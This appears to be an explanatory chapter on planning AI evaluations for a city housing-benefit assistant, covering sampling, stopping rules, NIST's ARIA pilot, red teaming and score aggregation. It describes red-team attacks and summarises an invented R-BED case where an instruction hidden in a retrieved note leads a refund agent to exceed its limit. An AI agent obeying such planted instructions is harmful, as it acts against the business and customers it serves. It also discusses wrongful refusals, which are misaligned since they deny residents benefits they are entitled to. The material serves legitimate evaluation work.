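Less fluent English can also lead to worse answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They rated aspects of each request, such as its vocabulary and organisation, on a four-point scale. For each extra point, response quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised answers.

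These effects are small, and the requests were for help with writing rather than questions about benefits, so the study can't explain the assistant's 8.3%. It does suggest that adding spelling mistakes to a caseworker's questions would be a poor way to imitate a second-language writer, because word choice and the order of the facts can matter too.

Testing several wordings of each question is useful, but the city must not count them as separate questions when it calculates the interval. Suppose its 600 questions were 100 situations in six wordings each, and the assistant always treated all six wordings alike. The assistant would then have refused 2 of the 100 situations. The rate would still be 2%, but the interval would run from about 0.6% to 7.0%.

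Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* lists four main causes of unstable results: wording, random variation between runs, disagreement between graders and the choice of questions. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, adding more questions won't help if graders disagree about what counts as a refusal.

### How the limit changes the answer

Suppose the city had set a limit of 3% before the test. The estimate of 2% would meet it, but the upper bound of 3.5% would not. The city should therefore also decide, before it sees the results, whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper bound.

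The assistant passes if only the estimate has to be below 3%, but fails if the upper bound does too. It would have passed this stricter rule only with 9 or fewer refusals. The city could also treat the result as inconclusive and test more questions. If the rate stayed at 2%, it would need about 1,120 questions in total to bring the upper bound down to 3%. Because of the uncertainty, the stricter rule makes the city pay for more testing or delay the launch, while the more lenient rule exposes residents to the risk that the true rate is above 3%.

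For second-language writers, both rules give the same result. Even the lower bound of their interval, 3.6%, is above the limit, so the city should apply the limit to them separately as well as to the overall rate.

A limit also needs a denominator. Earlier, the city estimated that 2,000 of its 5,000 monthly questions come from eligible residents. If the sample has the same mix, only 240 of the 600 questions came from people whom the assistant could wrongly refuse. Twelve refusals out of 240 is 5%, with an interval of 2.9% to 8.5%. The expected number of people harmed hardly changes, but the assistant now fails a 3% limit because the estimate itself is above it. Dividing by 240 gives the risk that an eligible resident faces, though a supplier would prefer to divide by 600, which gives only 2%.

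No statistical method can set the 3% limit. Some frameworks offer default limits, but these may not suit the city. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, converts different metrics to a common scale from "unacceptable" to "excellent". By default, it rates a model "excellent" if the model declines to answer no more than 5% of harmless questions. Declining to answer is usually less serious than a wrongful refusal of the kind the city is measuring, because the user knows they didn't get an answer. If the city applied the 5% limit to wrongful refusals, 250 a month would count as excellent. The framework allows evaluators to revise the limits and add tests for particular uses, and Raza and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs testing in practice.

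The city could instead base the limit on the service residents have now. If its telephone advisers wrongly turn away 1% of callers, an assistant that wrongly turned away 3% would leave people who switched to the chat worse off. Stating the limit as a number of people also helps, because a councillor who would accept "3%" might not accept 150 wrongful refusals a month, which is 3% of 5,000 monthly questions.

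### Which concerns should the city record in words?

Some ethical concerns can't be measured as amounts. For example, whether residents can appeal against what the assistant tells them is a legal question with the same answer for every user, so a percentage would add nothing.

Other concerns are so rare, or depend so much on the circumstances, that a rate would hide them. Suppose a resident writes that she has just left a violent husband. The assistant correctly explains that the city needs proof of his income for the months they lived together, and suggests that she ask him for his payslips. The caseworker finds no error in how the assistant explained the rules and grades the answer as correct. Even if the grading sheet had a category for dangerous advice, one case in 600 would be 0.2%, which is below any limit the city is likely to set.

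Averages can also conceal disagreement. An average rating of 3 out of 5 for the assistant's tone could mean that all residents find it acceptable, or that half find it friendly and half find it insulting. When groups consistently disagree about whether something is harmful, Yu and colleagues treat the disagreement as evidence of whose values a benchmark favours. The city would lose that evidence if it reported only the average.

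Wallach and colleagues stress that measurement can involve qualitative methods, so the city can use interviews and close reading alongside its counts. For each concern, the assessors could record the transcript passage, the people it affects, the reason for the objection and the views of anyone who disagrees. Developers need to know the reason for the objection to fix the problem. A score of 2 out of 5 for "dignity" would be easier to combine with other results, but developers couldn't tell from it that they need to stop the assistant from sending people back to a violent partner.

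Written concerns are also harder to compare between versions of the assistant, and a busy manager may read the table and skip the text. An assessor can present a personal dislike as an ethical problem. The city can reduce these risks by requiring a transcript for every concern, naming someone to respond to it, and deciding beforehand which kinds of concern would block the launch however rare they are. If the same concern keeps coming up, the city can build a test for it. For example, three transcripts about violent partners would justify writing 50 more questions on the subject and counting how often the assistant gives dangerous advice.

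## In what order are tests run, and when should an assessment stop?

The city now has 600 stored questions, a definition of a wrongful refusal and a few concerns written in words. The usual order, from stored questions to red teaming to field testing, exposes residents to the assistant as late as possible. A computer can put the 600 questions to the assistant overnight, and caseworkers can grade the answers within days. A wrong answer at this stage harms nobody, whereas in a field test it could lead a resident to lose their rent support.

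Cost is the other reason. Suppose that the city ends the assessment at the first failed test, and that the tests fail independently of one another. Test 1 costs c₁ and the assistant has a chance p₁ of failing it. Running test 1 before test 2 then costs c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, because the city pays for test 2 only if the assistant passes test 1. This is cheaper than the reverse order if

c₁ / p₁ < c₂ / p₂

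Suppose the stored questions cost 2,000 euros and half of all versions fail them, red teaming costs 8,000 euros and 40% fail, and a field trial costs 40,000 euros and half fail. The ratios of cost to failure rate are 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000, so the usual order is the cheapest, at an average of 18,000 euros against 44,600 for the reverse. But a cheap test shouldn't always go first. A 500-euro benchmark that only 1% of versions would fail has a ratio of 50,000, so it should come after red teaming, if the city runs it at all.

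Evaluation of medical AI follows a similar order. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) starts with the base model, then covers the product in its clinical setting, and ends with silent trials, pilots and staged rollouts. In a silent trial, the system runs alongside the normal service but nobody acts on its output. The city could do the same by having the assistant draft answers that only caseworkers see.

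### What each stage can and cannot reveal

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stored questions | Wrong answers to known kinds of question; faults that a change has introduced | Whether residents understand an answer, believe it or act on it |
| Red teaming | Failures that nobody had thought to write a question about | How often those failures happen in ordinary use |
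| Field testing | What residents actually ask, and what they think and do afterwards | Very rare harms, slow effects, and effects on people who never use the assistant |

The supplier tests the model before all three stages, but the results may not hold once the assistant reads the city's rulebook. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper based on practitioners' experience, points out that a product may also create risks that tests of the model never measured, such as unauthorised transactions.

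Field testing can avoid one weakness of published benchmarks, which is that a model may have seen them during training. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that nobody can easily anticipate the varied prompts of thousands of testers. But a field test is small compared with real use. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a trial with 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including even one case.

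### Stages and layers

Tests that are staged by cost and exposure can also be grouped into layers by what they study. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects wider systems such as society, the economy and the environment. In the paper's example of misinformation, capability tests can show whether a system produces false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and how the application presents them. Any effect on public trust also depends on things outside the system, such as whether people have fact-checking institutions.

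For the housing-benefit assistant, the first layer includes whether it states the right income limit, the second whether residents believe the assistant, and the third whether fewer eligible people in the city receive the benefit.

The three layers don't correspond to the three stages, because Weidinger and colleagues say that the layers have no chronological order and that evaluators can work on all of them at once. One method can also cover two layers. If a red teamer tricks the assistant into writing a false confirmation of benefit, the result shows what the assistant can do, and the time it took shows how easily an ordinary person could misuse it. None of the city's three stages properly covers the third layer. For example, a loss of 1% of applications would be nearly invisible in individual conversations but might show up in a year of the city's records.

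Some funders of development projects use four levels that combine the two ideas. In the Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief*, the first level is whether the AI system works as intended. The next three are whether the product engages users, whether it changes what they think, feel and do, and whether access to it improves people's lives. According to The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, teams may move back and forth between the levels, but there is a natural progression. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* therefore warns funders against asking for impact evaluations too early.

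That is sensible advice about spending, since there is little point in studying the effects of a product that may change next month. But the city has to prepare for the last level before launch, because it can't go back later and record how many eligible people applied without the assistant. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024) has a section on establishing a baseline and includes a hypothetical case study of a chatbot for citizens.

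*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) also recommends that evaluators follow people over time and measure how they manage without the AI after using it. The city could check whether residents who used the assistant can correctly report a change of income on their own six months later, which a two-week trial couldn't show.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The best-documented attempt to use all three kinds of test on the same applications is NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. One aim of NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) is to close gaps that make it hard to generalise from AI evaluations to the real world. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. The pilot plan required every application to undergo model testing (scripted prompts), red teaming and field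 testing, whatever the earlier results. The pilot can therefore give some idea of what an assessor would have missed by stopping early.

The applications dealt with television, food and travel, which stood in for more serious risks:

| Scenario | What the application had to do | The risk it stood in for | Scripted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything past a given episode | Easier access to private or dangerous information, such as on biological materials | 3 |
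| Meal Planner | Fit recipes to people's diets, allergies and preferences | Worse performance for some groups or languages | 8 |
| Pathfinder | Give factual and practical travel advice | False information that the application states with confidence | 5 |

Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that NIST will not run evaluations with people's real personal data. Testers can instead check whether an application withholds facts about fictional characters. People may use much the same methods to coax out real and fictional secrets, and NIST can reuse the fictional scenario for years.

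A stand-in can still mislead, because a developer may protect information on biological weapons far more heavily than the ending of a television series. An application that gives away spoilers might therefore protect dangerous information well. Pathfinder is the closest to the city's problem, but its errors are often easier to notice. Most travellers would see that a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu, one of NIST's examples of a false answer, is wrong, but few residents would notice that an answer used last year's income limit.

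The small sets of scripted prompts limit the pilot further. All three television prompts were about *Friends*, all eight meal prompts were about one Fourth of July menu, and all five travel prompts were about one trip to Baltimore. Even if the prompts had been a random sample, an application that made no mistakes could still have a true failure rate of up to 56% with three prompts, or 32% with eight, by the Wilson interval. Schwartz and colleagues deliberately kept this part small because they assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly, and they wanted only to confirm that the applications worked as claimed.

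In the pilot, red teamers tried to make the applications break their guardrails, the rules on what each application should share or withhold. An application could break a guardrail by revealing a spoiler or by being too cautious and withholding harmless information. Field testers pursued their own interests, such as a series they were watching or a trip they wanted to take, and then filled in a questionnaire.

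Field testers answered a question about whether the travel information had been false, but they could report only the errors they had noticed. NIST therefore planned to compare their impressions with the judgements of trained annotators who read the conversations. The city needs the same comparison, because a resident who believes a wrongful refusal is correct may well rate the assistant highly.

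Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues (NIST, 2025). Of the annotations, 964 concerned risk, including whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes a process of training, feedback, calibration and quality checks. Calibration means getting annotators to agree on how to apply the questions.

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
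|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | None listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Among the clear answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18% after calibration. Annotators may have learned to count fewer things as violations, or the calibrated set may contain conversations with fewer violations, since the two sets differ greatly in size and the published counts don't match them dialogue by dialogue. The 111 undecided answers are easier to interpret. Before calibration, annotators who reached the question couldn't answer it 15% of the time, which suggests that the definition of a violation needed work before anyone could base a stopping rule on it.

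NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for three applications. The television application scored 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing. Annotators found nothing wrong with the quality of its answers to scripted prompts. An assessor who stopped there would have missed the middling ratings that field testers gave it for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction.

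The meal planner's scores, by contrast, fell from 6.30 in model testing to 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. Stopping after the scripted prompts would have protected people if the first explanation is correct, but would have meant rejecting a decent product if the third is.

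The comparisons are rough because the user ratings came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, the questions differed between levels, and the scores have no confidence intervals. ARIA also has no pass mark. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme.

On 18 September 2026, NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which the agency's catalogue describes as outlining the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The main change seems to be that the manual helps people plan such evaluations, rather than reporting on NIST's own pilot. It is unclear whether it also changes the three levels, enlarges the prompt sets or adds stopping rules.

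### Can red teaming reassure anyone?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six reported exercises, mostly by AI companies, and surveyed the research literature. It found no consensus on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it or what counts as success. Some teams looked for specific dangers to national security, others for anything harmful. Testers with little time sometimes returned to topics where they could easily provoke bad output, so harder topics may have gone untested. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published examples of what they had found.

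They conclude that using red teaming to answer every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without making them much safer. Their six cases are about three years old, and practice may have improved since.

Defenders of red teaming mostly want it used alongside other tests. Feffer and colleagues cite Friedler and colleagues, who want it to use concrete definitions of harm and to accompany other evaluations. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, combine it with field testing. (Skeadas is head of red teaming at Humane Intelligence, which runs such exercises, and so has a professional interest in the method.) The critics would also keep it, but they propose questions for organisers to settle, including which version the team will attack, which weakness it is looking for, how much risk is acceptable and who will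 fix what it finds.

The two sides are therefore fairly close on how to use red teaming. It is harder to interpret an exercise in which testers find nothing serious. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but finding nothing may mean either that the assistant is safe or that the testers were unskilled, rushed or looking in the wrong place. I think the critics are right that such a result should reassure nobody by itself. It becomes somewhat more informative if the city records who the testers were, what they tried and how long they spent on each concern.

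*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise that Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024. The organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. Two teams attacked office software from four owners and also judged how useful a list of AI risks was as a guide to red teaming. People chosen for their skill should find more faults, but their success rate is weak evidence of how often an office worker would run into one.

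Fixed criteria can also make testers ignore surprises. Under the rubric by Choong and colleagues, the objective should be concrete and measurable, but the measures of success can change as testers discover new risks. The city could let testers add to its list of launch-blocking failures, but not remove anything from it.

### When to stop, repair, escalate or retest

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) links test results to a decision, such as deploying the system, blocking it, reducing its autonomy, sending cases to a person or undoing a change. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, has evaluators define success, including how much uncertainty they will accept, before they choose a method.

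There seems to be no ready-made set of stopping rules for a service like the city's. It could adopt these:

- Stop testing a version if its result is clearly over the limit, or if it can cause a grave harm that the city has no way to prevent.
- Repair the assistant if the city knows the cause of a failure. The repaired assistant is a new version and goes back to the stored questions.
- Escalate to someone who can cancel the launch if a new kind of harm appears or the assessors disagree about whether a result is acceptable. That person shouldn't be the project manager, who has a deadline to meet.
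- Retest on questions that the developers haven't seen. Otherwise they may have fixed only the cases that failed.

The city should also limit the number of retests. Suppose that an assistant wrongly refuses 3% of eligible residents, and that it passes if it makes no more than 3 wrongful refusals in 300 questions. It would pass by luck about 2% of the time. If the city retested the unchanged assistant with 300 new questions each time, it would have an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

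If the city stops testing early because of a bad result, it may reject a product that was good enough. Stopping early because of good results is riskier for residents, since the city would launch the assistant without checking for harms that appear only in use. A good result at one stage should therefore only qualify the assistant for the next.

### A plan for the housing-benefit assistant

The city keeps the limit of 3% of eligible residents, overall and for second-language writers separately.

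| Stage | Test | Move on | Repair or test more | Stop or pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored questions | 300 questions from eligible second-language writers and 300 from other eligible residents | At most 3 wrongful refusals in each group | 4 to 14 in either group | 15 or more in either group |
| 2. Red teaming | Twelve testers, including benefits advisers and residents, with fixed hours for each concern | No grave failure remains | A grave failure with a known cause | A grave failure that remains after two repairs |
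| 3. Field testing | 1,000 residents, about 400 of them eligible; caseworkers check every conversation the same day | At most 5 wrongful refusals | 6 or 7 | The eighth wrongful refusal, the third among second-language writers, or any grave harm |

The numbers for stage 1 come from the Wilson interval. With 3 wrongful refusals in 300, the whole interval is below 3%, and with 15 it is entirely above. Between those counts, the city can't tell whether the true rate is above or below 3%. Even a good assistant will often get an inconclusive result. If its true rate is 1% in both groups, it has only about a 42% chance of moving on at the first attempt. The city could plan one extension in advance, to 900 questions per group with at most 16 wrongful refusals in each, which would raise the chance to about 98%.

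In stage 2, the city decides beforehand which failures are grave, rather than limiting the number of successful attacks. Grave failures include a false confirmation of benefit and advice that sends someone back to a violent partner. Each one also becomes a set of new stored questions.

Stage 3 needs a rule that works while the trial is still running, since every wrongful refusal affects a real person. Caseworkers telephone anyone whom the assistant wrongly refuses. Among 400 eligible residents, an assistant with a true wrongful refusal rate of 1% would reach the overall rule's limit of eight about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would reach it about 91% of the time. Only about 60 of the 400 would be second-language writers, so they need a separate rule. At the 8.3% rate from the earlier test, they would account for about 5 wrongful refusals, which might not be enough to trigger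 the overall rule.

The caseworkers should also call a sample of residents who got correct answers. Suppose the assistant passes the first two stages and makes only 4 wrongful refusals in the third, but the caseworkers learn from these calls that 6% of eligible residents read "You appear to qualify", closed the chat and believed they had applied. The stored questions couldn't have exposed this because the answer was correct, and the red teamers had no reason to look for it. With 2,000 eligible residents asking each month, about 120 people a month would wait for a benefit they had never claimed, six times as many as the 20 wrongful refusals the city originally feared. Because this is a new kind of harm, the city's rules require it to pause the trial and refer the decision to someone who can cancel the launch.

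The repair might be as simple as adding "You have not applied yet" and a link to the form. The new version would go back to stage 1, and the city would need another, probably shorter, field trial to find out whether residents now apply. After launch, the city could compare its weekly sample of conversations with the trial results and look for new risks, both of which NIST recommends.

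## How are separate results combined into an overall judgement?

Suppose the repaired assistant gets through all three stages of testing. The city then has an error rate for all eligible residents, another for second-language writers, ratings of how clear the answers were, a list of failed attacks, and written concerns. Someone still has to combine these into one decision: approve, approve with conditions or reject.

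The city could use a weighted average, the worst score, a minimum score on each dimension, a profile without a total, or a written argument. These methods differ mainly in whether a good result on one dimension can make up for a bad result on another. Decision theorists call a rule compensatory if it allows this and non-compensatory if it doesn't, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains.

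### Weighted averages

For a weighted average, assessors score each dimension, such as accuracy or privacy, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ

Each q is a score from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The weights are value judgements about how much of one good the assessors would give up for another. If accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and privacy 0.2, the city would accept a loss of 0.1 on accuracy for a gain of 0.2 on privacy.

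A high total can hide a serious failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any set of weights that are all above zero. Suppose avoiding wrongful refusals has a weight of 0.4. An assistant that scores 0 on this and 1 on everything else gets a total of 0.6, so it ranks above an assistant that scores 0.5 on everything. The paper concludes that a total may be used to rank systems that have already met their limits, but shouldn't be used to decide whether they have met them.

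*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that components with equal weights can still contribute unequally to a total if their variances differ. If every supplier scores between 0.90 and 0.92 for privacy and between 0.4 and 0.9 for clarity, equal weights will let clarity almost entirely determine the ranking. Sensible weights also depend on the range of scores. A council might accept slightly less privacy in exchange for clarity within that narrow range, but not if privacy could fall to 0.3.

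A geometric average multiplies scores instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls the result down much further than in an ordinary average. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) uses one to test whether language models pick up the runway, altitude and other parts of an aviation instruction. If a model misses one of four equally weighted parts and gets the other three right, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the geometric average is about 0.06. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the weights of the most important parts by 20%. That is reassuring for choosing between models, but a small change in the weights could still move a model across a pass mark.

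Some tools leave the weight to the reader. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines a model's safety score s with its capability c, both out of 100:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

For a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60, the grade is 90 when the weight w is 0, 60 when w is 0.5 and 40 when w is 1. A reader can see how much the grade depends on the weight, but someone who wants a particular grade can also look for the weight that produces it.

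### The worst score, and NIST's index

Using the worst score as the overall score prevents good scores from hiding a bad one. It also assumes that equal scores are equally bad on every dimension, so a 6 out of 10 for risk of rudeness matters as much as a 6 for risk of leaking data. The likely error is overlooking the other scores, including any improvements in them.

NIST's ARIA pilot used this rule in its Contextual Robustness Index, the source of the 0-to-10 scores described earlier (higher means riskier). The index is a measurement tree with individual answers and annotations at the bottom. Each point above them summarises the ones below using a rule the designers choose.

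| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Published total | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

The published totals match the worst score among the three testing levels, and Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the top of the tree takes the maximum. For red teaming and field testing, the tree averages the annotators' and users' scores. In C's field test, for example, annotators gave 3.56 and users gave 2.03, for an average of about 2.80. Model testing used only annotators.

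An average across the levels would have given C a score of 4.16 instead of 6.30. Using the maximum also means that some improvements don't change the total. If C's developer halved the risk scores in red teaming and field testing, the average would fall to 3.13, but the total would still be 6.30.

The maximum tends to pick up chance errors too. If three tests have the same true score but each has some random error, the highest result will usually be too high. Greenberg and colleagues note that C's high scores in model testing came from small samples and carried through to the total.

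Choices lower in the tree can also change the total. The tree combines field testers' answers using the median (the middle value) instead of the mean. B's five questionnaire items scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, B's field-testing score would fall to about 3.46, and its total would become its red-teaming score of 3.55 instead of 4.29. The 0.00 was for revealing spoilers, the main thing the television application had to avoid, but the median would still be 5.00 if that score had been 4.

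NIST warns that comparisons between the applications "are not meaningful", because each had a different task. The scores of 6.30 for application C, the meal planner, and 2.88 for the travel application therefore do not show that the meal planner is riskier.

Greenberg and colleagues define a stricter way to compare two trees of the same design, in which one application counts as less risky only if its score is no higher at any point in the tree. A scored lower than C at all three levels, but its field testers rated its accuracy as riskier (3.33, against 2.03 for C). Even if A and C had done the same task, neither would count as less risky under this definition. Low scores at some points can't offset a higher score at another, but the comparison will often be unable to rank two applications.

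NIST intends to explore weights for the index. Future versions will let agencies adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk, according to GovCIO Media & Research. This could make a total more useful to the agency that adjusted the scores, but harder to compare with other agencies' totals.

### Minimum limits

With minimum limits, a system passes only if it meets the limit on every dimension. Assessors make a value judgement when they set each limit and when they decide that no benefit elsewhere can excuse a failure. If the limit for wrongful refusals is 3%, a helpful assistant with a rate of 3.1% fails and a mediocre one with a rate of 2.9% passes, although the difference between the rates may be due to chance.

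Each added limit also raises the chance that an acceptable assistant fails by bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The city can reduce this risk by testing more cases or by setting limits only for harms that would justify a rejection.

Some methods combine limits with an average. *AgentAudit* (2026) scores AI agents on ten components and adds up the weighted scores, but caps the total at 30 if the score for security, faithful use of tools or integrity of execution is 29.9 or lower. With equal weights, an agent that scores 29 for security and 100 for everything else would total 92.9, which the cap reduces to 30. One more point for security would raise the total to 93. The cap reveals a failure that the average would hide, but anyone who sees only the total might think that the agent had improved greatly.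 *AgentAudit* also reports all ten component scores, which show how small the change was.

### Profiles and written arguments

A profile reports each result separately and leaves the weighing to the reader. Raza and colleagues report scores on eight dimensions, each with a confidence interval, but give no total, because a total could hide a combination such as strong performance and weak safety. Choosing the dimensions is still a value judgement, since readers can't weigh a result that the profile omits. A profile also makes it easy to decide first and justify the decision afterwards. One councillor can cite the assistant's privacy score and another its errors with second-language writers, and both can claim that the profile supports them.

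A written argument states a conclusion, the claims it depends on and the evidence for each claim. Safety engineers call this a safety case. Its writers make value judgements about which claims need support and how much evidence is enough. The main danger is that good writing can make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

*R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) sets out fixed rules intended to reduce this danger. Assessors mark each claim as supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. They may count a safeguard only if they have evidence that it works. An unresolved claim about a severe or irreversible harm prevents full deployment, although a restricted launch may still be possible.

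Srivastava's invented example is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, an instruction hidden in a retrieved note led the agent to request a refund above its limit. When testers forced 25 such requests, the server blocked them all. But with only 25 attempts, the server's true failure rate could be as high as 13.7%, which is more than the 10% allowed. The claim that the server blocks these refunds therefore stays unresolved.

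The owners then add an independent authorisation check, and a separate team forces 60 more requests. None succeeds, which lowers the upper bound to 6.0% and supports the claim. The owners have absolutely prohibited unauthorised refunds, but nobody yet has evidence from realistic use that the agent never completes one. Under the rules, they may therefore run only a limited pilot, with 5% of customer requests for 30 days.

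Because the agent's replies were plausible, an average could easily have hidden the fact that evidence was missing. But Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The example uses made-up numbers, and nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

### When one dimension improves at the expense of another

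Sometimes a change improves one dimension and makes another worse. A model that fits past decisions more closely may be more accurate but also reproduce the biases in those decisions. A simpler model may be easier to explain but make more mistakes.

Suppose the city tries two sets of instructions for its assistant. With the flexible instructions, residents describe their situation in their own words. With the standard instructions, the assistant asks everyone the same short questions. The questions help second-language writers, but some fluent writers no longer mention unusual circumstances that affect their claim.

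| Instructions | Wrongful refusals among 300 second-language writers | Wrongful refusals among 1,700 other eligible residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 21 (7.0%) | 5 (0.3%) | 26 (1.3%) |
| Standard | 6 (2.0%) | 34 (2.0%) | 40 (2.0%) |

The flexible instructions produce 14 fewer wrongful refusals a month, while the standard ones treat the two groups equally. The city would choose the flexible version if it judged by the overall error rate, but the standard version if it applied a 3% limit to each group. More testing would make the figures more precise, but the city would still have to decide whether equal treatment is worth 14 more wrongful refusals a month.

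There are reasonable arguments for both versions. A city would choose the flexible one if it wants to harm as few people as possible, and the standard one if it thinks residents shouldn't face a much higher risk because of their English. However, the standard version would harm 29 more of the other residents.

The city should first look for a way to avoid the conflict. It could offer the standard questions only to residents who want them, or let the assistant ask whether anything unusual applies. If a conflict remains, the right priority depends on how the system is used. For an assistant that drafts press notices, the city might reasonably put overall accuracy first, because an editor checks the text. Using the same weights for every AI system would make assessments easier to compare, but couldn't reflect such differences. A sensible compromise is to set default priorities for each kind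 of use and require a written reason for departing from them.

### Is a total worth having?

The strongest argument for a total score is that it can weight errors by their consequences, unlike a simple count. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives a model one point for each correct answer and, for each wrong one, subtracts a penalty that depends on the error. Suppose two versions of the assistant each answer 588 of 600 questions correctly, an accuracy of 98%. If one makes 12 mistakes about opening hours, with a penalty of 1 point each, its average score is 0.96. If the other makes 12 wrongful refusals, with a penalty of 50 points each, its average score is −0.02.

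R-BED also takes account of consequences, although it doesn't produce a total risk score. For harms with a measurable loss, Srivastava multiplies three quantities:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average loss when harm occurs

If the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of eligible residents, half of those refused never apply, and each person who never applies loses 2,400 euros, the expected loss is 12 euros per eligible resident, or 24,000 euros a month for 2,000 residents. If follow-up calls reduced the share who never apply from half to a tenth, the loss would fall to 4,800 euros a month. This helps the city decide whether the calls are worth their cost.

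The formula covers only harm that follows from a failure. Srivastava treats harm from correct behaviour separately. The city has already seen this kind of harm, when residents read "You appear to qualify" and believed they had applied. Srivastava also refuses to convert losses such as dignity into money and add them to financial losses. The city could therefore use the formula to compare follow-up calls with another safeguard against wrongful refusals, but not to decide how many euros would offset advice that sends someone back to a violent partner.

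The objection to adding results into a total is more fundamental. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) set three conditions for people to have good grounds to rely on what a system tells them: the system communicates its limits, users can inspect and challenge its answers, and it doesn't discount the knowledge of particular groups. Each condition has its own threshold, and exceeding one can't make up for missing another. An assistant that cites its sources perfectly still fails if it ignores what second-language writers tell it about their own lives.

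Karnatak and colleagues cite IatroBench, a medical benchmark that presented the same 22 clinical cases as questions from either a patient or a doctor. Across five models, questions from a doctor received more complete guidance. A profile that gave completeness its own score would still hide this gap if that score were a single average over both groups.

They accept that a total can summarise broad performance, and don't specify where the thresholds should lie. Their argument is philosophical, with cases chosen to illustrate it, so it doesn't show that assessors make better decisions with a profile. Raza and colleagues offer no such evidence either. NIST takes a middle position, with an index that has a total but also lets readers see the scores beneath it. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number "is often insufficient".

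Whether a total is reasonable depends largely on who bears the losses. A company that pays for all its assistant's mistakes can sensibly add them up in money, because the gains and losses are both its own. The city can't do this so easily. If its assistant gives most residents faster answers but wrongly turns away a few, the residents who gain can't compensate those who lose, and may never learn who was turned away. A total is most useful to the city for comparing versions that already meet its limits.

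### Three decisions from the same evidence

Suppose the city runs another field trial of the same size with the repaired assistant. The city scores each rate of wrongful refusals, giving 100 for a rate of 0% and 0 for a rate of 5% or more, and sets a pass mark of 75 for the weighted average.

| Dimension | Result | Limit | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals, all eligible residents | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | At most 3% | 80 | 40% |
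| Wrongful refusals, second-language writers | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | At most 3% | 33 | 15% |
| Privacy | 95 | At least 70 | 95 | 15% |
| Clarity | 90 | At least 70 | 90 | 15% |
| Explaining how to appeal | 95 | At least 70 | 95 | 15% |

The assistant passes with a **weighted average** of 79, so the city would approve it. But the decision depends on the weights. If the city gave 25% to all eligible residents and 30% to second-language writers, the total would be 72 and the assistant would fail.

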